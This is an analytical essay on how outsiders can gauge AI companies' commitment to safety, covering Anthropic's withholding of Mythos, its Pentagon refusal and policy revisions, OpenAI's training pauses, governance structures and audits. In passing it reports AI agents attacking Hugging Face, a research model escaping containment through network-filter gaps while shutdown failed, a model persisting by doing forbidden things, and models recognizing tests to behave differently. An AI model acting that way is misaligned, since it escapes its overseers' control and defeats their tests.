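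Anthropic's larger sacrifice was forgoing sales to everyone else, but it did not forgo them for long. It had said from the beginning that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, and it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic described Fable's capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview. Within days of the release, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable, but any sales Anthropic lost under that order are not evidence of its own restraint.

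By September the precaution had led to two separate products. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while Mythos accepts more of them from vetted organizations. Customers have to apply for the less restricted version, which may be good for business as well as security.

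Anyone with an account could confirm that Mythos was not on general sale, and Google Cloud advertised it as a private preview for select customers. Partners could also see whether it found real flaws in their software, but they could not check Anthropic's reason for restricting it.

A shortage of computing power is another plausible reason for withholding Mythos. Its high price suggests that it was expensive to run, although the price could also reflect what partners were willing to pay. If Anthropic had no spare chips, a general release would have taken capacity from customers of its other models, so withholding Mythos might have sacrificed almost no revenue. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits, since banks would have sued if criminals had used a newly released Mythos to break into them.

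Marketing is another possible motive, since news that a product is too powerful to sell is effective advertising. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has complained more generally that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. A company without a commitment to safety might well have started with a small group of large customers if it had the same model. But unless it was short of chips, it would have had less reason to keep everyone else waiting for nine weeks while rivals caught up.

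### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to do military work. An analysis from Fudan University notes that the company introduced Claude Gov, a series of models for national security customers, in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million the next month. But Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it did not agree.

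Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that after Anthropic held to its limits in February 2026, the department carried out the threat by cutting its use of Claude and applying the label. Hours later, the article adds, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The label put much more than one contract at risk, because defense contractors might also have had to drop Claude. Anthropic sued, and its chief financial officer told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

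Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation that the department had made under a different law. Lin's ruling was about the government's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's limits were sincere or wise. The ruling limited the damage to Anthropic, but the company could not have counted on that when it refused.

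Of the four cases, this one is the easiest to verify. The customer punished Anthropic for refusing, which confirmed the refusal, and Anthropic described its losses in court, where false statements are a crime, though it still had a reason to estimate them on the high side. Outsiders could also see a rival facing a similar choice. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Atlas Daily describes the deal as leaving broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. If OpenAI got the same limits in practice, the two companies differed mainly in negotiating style; otherwise, they separated in the way Spence's model requires.

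According to the Fudan analysis, Anthropic used its limits on military work to build a reputation for responsibility and strengthen its market position. Anthropic did gain some goodwill. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and employees who dislike autonomous weapons may have been more willing to stay. But a company that cared only about revenue would have had to value this goodwill more than the business of a federal customer and any contractors the label scared off. That seems unlikely, though such a company might have bet that the government was bluffing.

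But the refusal is ambiguous evidence of concern for safety. Amodei's argument that current models are too unreliable to control weapons by themselves was about safety, but his objection to mass surveillance was about civil liberties. A company could refuse both uses on principle and still neglect the risk that its models deceive their testers. Accepting both could also be the choice of a very careful company that trusts an elected government to decide. Anthropic itself loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, at about the same time as it refused the Pentagon.

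### OpenAI stops training twice

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company intended to release. Reinforcement learning has a model try many actions and strengthens the ones that score well. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold after the two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that work for customers continued.

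The second pause followed another escape on September 20, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

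OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no figure, and outsiders could not see whether any chips sat idle. OpenAI did abandon the training run that had escaped and plan a fresh one, losing the computing power already used on the first. It also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. That is $200 million for every $1 billion of computing, or four times the yearly payroll of the hypothetical 100-person safety team. The monitoring continues after the pauses end, so in the long run it could easily cost more than they did.

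Another explanation is that OpenAI was containing an accident. A chemical company would stop a leaking plant because its insurers and neighbors would demand it, whatever its managers cared about. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had begun a broader change in how AI companies think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026), which also suggests that companies were reacting to events.

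OpenAI had already made a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework, to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Continuing as before would have risked openly breaking its own rules, and EU law requires frontier companies to have such rules.

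Limited computing power could also have been a factor. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because demand for Astra had strained its capacity. A company loses less by pausing research if it can use the chips to serve waiting customers. Nothing shows that OpenAI did this, and the subscription freeze came between the two pauses.

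The political rewards were mixed. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and TechSpot adds that public calls by Altman and Amodei for a slowdown had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thought the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. In the worked example, that confidence is R, the reward for being believed.

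Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it had its own escapes to deal with. Beijing Business Today reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, their pay comes to $75 million a year, and Anthropic also gives up whatever products they would have built. Customers also want reliable products, so this too is partly ordinary business.

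### Before the accident or after it

Anthropic held back in the first three cases before any of the harms it feared had happened, while OpenAI paused after harm had occurred. Like safety spending, a pause is weaker evidence of a company's values after a serious incident than before one. Suppose a pause costs $300 million and another incident would cost the company $5 billion. The pause saves money on average if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than 6 percentage points, which managers could easily believe just after an attack. If they had expected a reduction of only 1 point before the attack, worth $50 million, they would not have paused for profit alone.

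Critics can more easily dismiss a pause as theater when nothing has gone wrong, however, because nobody sees the accident that it prevented.

A pause that starts with an accident can still be evidence of a company's commitment to safety if it outlasts the repairs. A company indifferent to safety would restart as soon as the immediate danger to itself had passed. OpenAI blocked the September escape route in two separate layers of its defenses, then kept the pause in place for further adversarial testing. It also held back its largest run in August after other training had resumed. Outsiders don't know when the immediate danger to OpenAI had passed, so they can't tell how much of the 11 days was extra.

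The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra falls between the two kinds of restraint. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its release on September 28 because of concerns raised by its researchers. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", having become more persistent at finishing tasks. The model had caused no public disaster, but the announcement came during the second pause and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House. Customers also have little use for an assistant that persists by doing things they have forbidden. The researchers' concerns, the political timing or the commercial interest could each have been enough to cause the delay.

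OpenAI has since argued for deciding such matters in advance. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further and calls for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and warned that a company holding back alone can fall behind. The proposal does not specify the first threshold. If OpenAI named one and then stopped on reaching it, without an accident to explain the decision, outsiders would learn more than they did from either pause.

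### Larger than a payroll, and harder to read

The sums below are rough illustrations, since none of the companies has published the loss.

| Action | Assumption | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Employing 100 safety staff for a year | $500,000 each | $50 million |
| Withholding Mythos for nine weeks | General release would have added sales of $3 billion a year | About $520 million |
| Withholding Mythos for nine weeks | No spare chips, so new sales would have replaced old ones | Close to zero |
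| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Anthropic loses the full contract and nothing else | Up to $200 million |
| Pausing for 11 days in September | A model worth $10 billion a year arrives 11 days late | About $300 million |

Most of these figures are several times the payroll, and the two for Mythos show how much such estimates depend on the assumption. An outsider's estimate of a safety team's pay might be off by a factor of two or three, while plausible estimates of forgone revenue can range from nothing to half a billion dollars. The company's managers know more, but they too can only estimate what would have happened, and they have a reason to remember the sacrifice as large.

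As with hiring, the size of the loss relative to the company matters. A loss of $300 million is 0.6 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion. The full Pentagon contract was a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026. The threatened loss of billions was much larger, and it is the main reason the Pentagon dispute stands out.

These decisions are also rare. An outsider can look at a company's safety staff every year, but may wait years for the company to face an expensive choice in public, and some companies never do. Google DeepMind has had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, so nobody knows how it would have behaved in one. A company that has not publicly given up revenue may be careless, or it may have spotted dangerous work early and dropped it before there was anything to announce.

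Spending on safety staff and forgone revenue are most useful as evidence when considered together. A company with a safety team has people who could object to a launch, and a delayed launch shows that their objections can succeed. OpenAI says its researchers' concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, so that short delay is better evidence of the safety staff's influence than the team's size.

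## Public promises and governance structures that make retreat costly

A company that delays a launch shows what it was willing to give up that time. Outsiders also want to know what it will do next time, when the sacrifice may be larger and different people may be in charge. Companies try to reassure them with public promises and with corporate structures that give someone other than the managers a say. Both are attempts at tying hands, or sending signals that are easy to send but damaging to go back on.

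### What makes a promise expensive to break

Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $300 million, the earlier estimate for OpenAI's 11-day pause, and being caught breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost customers and recruits. If outsiders have a 50 percent chance of noticing a breach, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $500 million, so even a company with no interest in safety will keep it. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected cost falls to $200 million, and such a company will break the promise.

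The company may also have a cheaper way out, which is to change the promise. Write q for the chance that outsiders notice a breach, L for the loss if they do, and A for the cost of openly amending the promise. Then

cost of retreat = min(q × L, A).

If amending the promise would cost the company in the example only $100 million in bad publicity, the company will amend it whether the chance of a breach being detected is 50 percent or 20 percent. A quiet breach would be cheaper only if that chance were below 10 percent.

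A promise is credible only if people can agree on when it applies, outsiders can see a breach, someone is able and willing to penalize the company for one, and the company can't easily rewrite the promise. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power had no schedule, so outsiders could not agree on whether OpenAI had broken it.

Without a law or contract, the penalty for breaking a promise has to come from people who deal with the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The same recruits could punish Anthropic for dropping a practice, if they noticed and had somewhere better to go.

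### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, according to the summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modeled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain ability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply the next level's safeguards. If those safeguards weren't ready, PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

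Nick Joseph, an Anthropic cofounder who ran its model training, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that once a model reached the third level, Anthropic could not earn revenue from it without working safeguards. Safety teams would then be under the same pressure to deliver as product teams, and a product manager who wanted to launch would have a reason to help them get staff and chips. Joseph also liked that the policy required the safeguards to work, which is a more demanding test than how much Anthropic had spent on them.

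His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the objections that companies might drop their policies, that nobody could measure dangerous abilities reliably, and that the necessary safeguards might not exist in time. Wiblin thought the policies were a solid step forward but expected that they would eventually need legislation and outside bodies to run them.

For a while the promise worked much as Joseph described. Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet the third level's standard led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, and it activated the standard in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within about eight months of the original. But Anthropic also says it could meet the third level at reasonable cost, so the promise had not yet required a large sacrifice. In the month the standard took effect, Anthropic also removed sophisticated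 insiders from the list of thieves that its security had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That may well be right, but Anthropic was setting the requirements it had to meet.

### The revision of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are in the industry list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

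Anthropic promised more disclosure in place of the pause. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that it could no longer argue they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. One was security against the most capable spy agencies,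 which a RAND report describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined those levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is coherent, and it resembles the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. But because that theory was already available, Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not follow. It still made an unconditional promise, and received credit for it.

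Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. This could also discourage other companies from making commitments, since their executives can reasonably ask why they should promise what Anthropic could not.

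In Anthropic's defense, it changed the policy openly, explained what had failed, and did so before the later levels made a change unavoidable. A company that wanted to deceive people could have kept the impressive wording and quietly judged every model to be just short of the threshold. Anthropic's openness makes its statements more believable without making its promises more binding.

The revision also gives some idea of A, the cost of amending, since customers imposed no visible penalty. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion in the month of the revision, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Revenue might have grown even faster without the revision, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in the same month brought it goodwill that could have hidden the damage.

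### What the current policy binds Anthropic to

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The trust can't veto changes, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic amended the policy four times between February and July. One amendment strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Another cut guaranteed access to a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

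The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a clear trigger. Anthropic considers the threshold met if, among other conditions, AI is plausibly a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of progress. The evaluator METR, which had access to confidential data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

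On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than the ones it had. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Under the policy, the consequences are mainly more logging of AI development, more security research, closer tests of Claude's behavior and outside review of the reports, none of which is a pause. If meeting the threshold had required a pause, the difference between 1.97 and 2 might have been worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to prefer the lower number. Softening the consequences may have made it easier for the company to admit that it had met the threshold.

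The modest goals are easier to check. In February Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, to build a system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished the system in October. The company had only moderate confidence of success when it published the goal, so it risked some embarrassment, although the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

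### OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival

Other companies and founders have tied their hands in different ways.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Mainly staff, recruits and customers | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI's charter clause | OpenAI's own board; possibly state attorneys general | OpenAI |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by replacing directors | Trustees with others, or enough stockholders without them |
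| Public benefit corporation status | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Stockholders, by vote |
| Founders' pledges to give | Nobody, until they transfer the money | The founders |

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. On paper, this is an exceptionally expensive promise. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

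OpenAI's charter promises help to a rival that shares its values, is careful enough and is close to success, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival meets those conditions. It can therefore avoid the obligation indefinitely by finding that no rival qualifies, and an outsider could not prove the finding wrong. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and competition authorities might object if two leading companies joined forces. A rival has no obvious right to sue for the promised help. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the charity that controls OpenAI, but it would be very unusual for them to force a company to assist a competitor. Even Musk, a cofounder, failed to persuade a jury that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission.

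The clause might still influence employees who took it seriously when they joined. As evidence to an outsider, it is close to cheap talk.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people other than the founders legal power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says the directors the trust elects will make up a majority of the board. A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust can impose a penalty that newspapers and customers cannot.

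The trust's power has been weaker in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could elect four of seven directors in early October, but one of its seats was vacant and the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. He would have decided the vote if the three directors chosen by the trust had opposed the other three.

A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a failsafe to protect stockholders and explains that the required majority grows over time. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know how large the majority must be or how easily a few big investors could reach it.

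In the planned public offering, the founders will receive a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters. The share is meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It could protect an expensive safety decision from investors who want higher profits, but only if the founders want to make that decision. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees might refuse if they thought the trust was right about a danger, but many have much of their wealth in Anthropic stock.

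Mowshowitz also considers the trust a body for good governance, not for AI safety in particular. Its directors in October were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, all known mainly for running large organizations. The trustees do have one power aimed directly at the race between companies: both they and the board must approve Anthropic's Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same risks anyway.

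Nobody outside Anthropic has seen its trust stop something profitable. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. OpenAI's history suggests this test is worthwhile, because its board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not sustain the decision against staff opposition.

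### Corporate purpose and private wealth

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which at Anthropic is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them a good defense if stockholders sue over profits given up for safety, a lawsuit that an ordinary company's board might worry about.

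But the law does much more to permit caution than to require it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A person harmed by an AI system can't sue the directors under this duty. Judges accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have made it, and a board could defend most launches under that standard. By default, a majority of the voting stock can remove the status.

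A company can also give up benefit corporation status with little public attention. Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up the status in 2024. CNBC reported this more than a year later, so the change did almost no harm to xAI's reputation at the time. Anthropic makes its own status somewhat more informative by publishing an annual progress report. In the 2026 edition, the company assesses itself against five aims, and the trust adds a closing commentary (Anthropic, 2026).

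Founders who pledge to give away most of their wealth have less to gain personally from taking risks. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Altman signed the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise to donate most of theirs. If a founder owns 2 percent of a company and releasing a model early would add $10 billion to its value, her stake would rise by $200 million, but she would keep only $40 million of that after donating 80 percent.

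However, she may want the other $160 million just as much for the causes she supports, and the pledge doesn't make fame or winning less attractive. She can also change her mind, since such pledges are usually moral commitments, not contracts. Once she irrevocably transfers stock to a charity, the donation is a sunk cost and better evidence of generosity than the pledge, but she could still be wrong about how dangerous her company's models are.

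### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's publicly disclosed behavior against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent.

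The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Their average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 got zero. The scores depend on disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret defenses would also get zero, and a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. But if outsiders can't tell negligent companies from secretive ones, they can't punish only the negligent ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way others can verify.

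No company faced a formal penalty for a low score, and the White House Accord of 2026 is also voluntary. OpenAI's high score could reflect real care, but it could also reflect good documentation of commitments that demanded little. Most of the companies' promises were light enough that a rival uncommitted to safety could have made them too.

### A model of promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what penalties add to voluntary safety promises. In its model, two companies race through a series of rounds toward a large prize. Precautions cost money and slow a company down, but skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

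In one set of numbers they used, a careful company takes 100 rounds to finish the race, a careless company is 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is 10,000. Each round, the companies also share a market worth 4, and precautions cost 1. If carelessness has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, one company's average payoff per round is as follows:

| Its own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
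|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each company gets 51 if both act safely and 38.5 if both cut corners, yet each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. At this speed advantage, this conflict between individual and shared interests arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, both companies gain from cutting corners. Above it, companies tend to act safely without intervention.

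Han and colleagues then let the companies promise to be safe before the race. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and companies that never promise face no penalty. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Makes the promise? | Conduct | Punishes a rival's breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partner | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe | No |
| Quietly safe | No | Always safe | No |
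| False partner | Yes | Always unsafe | No |
| Openly unsafe | No | Always unsafe | No |
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe | Yes |

Honest and false partners who make the promise pay the same cost each round, so paying it doesn't show which partners are honest. Similarly, education can't distinguish between Spence's workers if it costs them all the same. Without a penalty, a false partner would earn 76.2, minus that cost, by exploiting an honest one.

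The penalty falls only on those who break their word. In one version, the honest company enforces it, which reduces the cheater's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the enforcer's by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, so the cheater now loses the race. In another version, an outside institution imposes the penalty, so the honest company doesn't have to slow down. Han and colleagues found that voluntary promises with either kind of sanction led to socially beneficial outcomes across the short races they considered. Punishing all risk-taking did worse in some cases because it also discouraged companies from taking worthwhile risks.

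The model makes enforcement look easier than it is. In the model, a company learns after one round that its partner has cheated, but outsiders still don't know what happened to the 20 percent of its compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment research. It is also unclear how one AI company could slow another down, other than by hiring away its researchers. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. Counting bystanders' losses would make fewer risks worthwhile and weaken the case for letting companies choose whether to promise.

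### Promises that depend on rivals

The honest partner in this model makes a conditional commitment, which binds a company only if its rivals make the same commitment. AI Lab Watch recommends such commitments for measures that would be useful if every frontier company took them but costly and ineffective if only one did. It also says the company should explain what would convince it that the others had joined.

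In the earlier example from Askell and colleagues, with even odds that the rival is careful, unconditional caution was worth 2 and cutting corners 2.5. A company that can see what its rival does and match it gets 4 when both are careful and 2 when both cut corners, an average of 3. Matching is the best choice even if the company rather distrusts its rival, because it is never the only careful one. If cutting corners against a careful rival were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would gain 1 by breaking its promise, and only a penalty larger than 1 would stop it.

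Conditional promises also reduce the problem Yoder described, that reassurance tends to be burdensome for honest senders. A careful company can make one without falling behind, because it has to slow down only when its rivals do. It has less excuse for refusing, so refusing a conditional promise reveals more about a company than refusing to stop unilaterally.

Since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic has made two conditional commitments about models that reach the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are careful, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor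 is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to.

How firmly a safety promise binds a company depends heavily on what the company must do when it doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about them, so it is free to continue without that evidence, which it concedes it will often lack. OpenAI chose the opposite default in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but had to keep its own safeguards in place if it didn't know what its rivals were doing.

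Conditional promises can also fail because everyone waits for someone else to start. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as saying that the company would not slow the frontier alone. By November 30, however, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and Amodei was calling for legislation to govern the pace of the whole industry. Companies that want to match each other's caution without waiting for such a law need someone they all trust to check that the others have slowed down.

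## Outside audits, government tests and required safety teams

Outsiders can infer an AI company's commitment to safety from a costly signal, or they can check a particular claim, such as that the company tests whether each model would help with biological weapons before releasing it. Similarly, an employer who doubts the value of a diploma can hire the applicant for a trial week and watch the work instead of inferring ability from what the applicant spent on education.

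Inspection makes a company's motives less important. If an inspector confirms that safety tests took place, it hardly matters whether managers ordered them out of concern or for publicity. But the inspector can only confirm past tests. Skipping them next year might be worth billions, and whether the company still runs them will depend on what its managers want and how others could penalize them for stopping.

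Inviting an outside audit can also be a costly signal. Suppose an audit costs any company 10 in fees and staff time, and a damaging finding costs it another 300. A careful company with a 10 percent chance of such a finding expects to pay 40, while a careless company with a 60 percent chance expects to pay 190. If the reward for being believed is 150, as in the worked example, only the careful company invites an audit. This satisfies Spence's condition, because a thorough audit has a higher expected cost for the careless company.

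If each company can choose what the auditors examine, the careless one may be able to steer them away from its worst problems. If that cuts its chance of a damaging finding to 20 percent, it expects to pay only 70, so it invites the auditors too. Outsiders who hear that a company has agreed to an audit therefore need to know who set the audit's scope.

### Ten mechanisms from 2020

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. Miles Brundage (then at OpenAI), Shahar Avin and dozens of colleagues addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published that April. They called a claim verifiable if people could use evidence and arguments to assess whether it was true, and proposed ten mechanisms for producing the evidence.

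| Kind | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Outside audits; red-team exercises, in which people try to make a system fail; payments for finding bias or safety flaws; shared records of incidents |
| Software | Audit trails of how developers built a system and what it did; interpretability; ways to train models on data without exposing the data |
| Hardware | Secure chips; precise measurement of the computing power a project uses; computing power for academics who want to test companies' claims |

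Companies took up red-teaming fairly quickly, since it also helps them fix their products. They had less reason to publish precise measurements of computing power. When OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power three years later, it did not say how it would measure that share.

Brundage later described what outsiders would need to believe before they could stop worrying about an AI developer. They should be highly confident that the developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, help someone else cause one, or allow the theft of technology that could cause one. They should be able to trust that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that it plans no deliberate harm and that they would see warning signs in time if its plans changed. In his view, no pre-release test of a model had come close to this standard by 2024.

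He says the standard is hard to meet because AI has too many uses for anyone to check them all, and because the evidence that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Inspections have failed even for cars, which do far fewer things. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Anyone who tests a model like Claude Opus 4.6 now faces the same problem, that the product may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

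Arms control makes Brundage more hopeful. Rival governments inspect each other's nuclear weapons sites, and international inspectors visit chemical factories without revealing the factories' processes. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions to test their detection methods. Brundage wants similar trials with AI companies, and rewards for people who expose false claims, for example by revealing that a company showed auditors a different model from the one it uses.

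### Four levels of assurance

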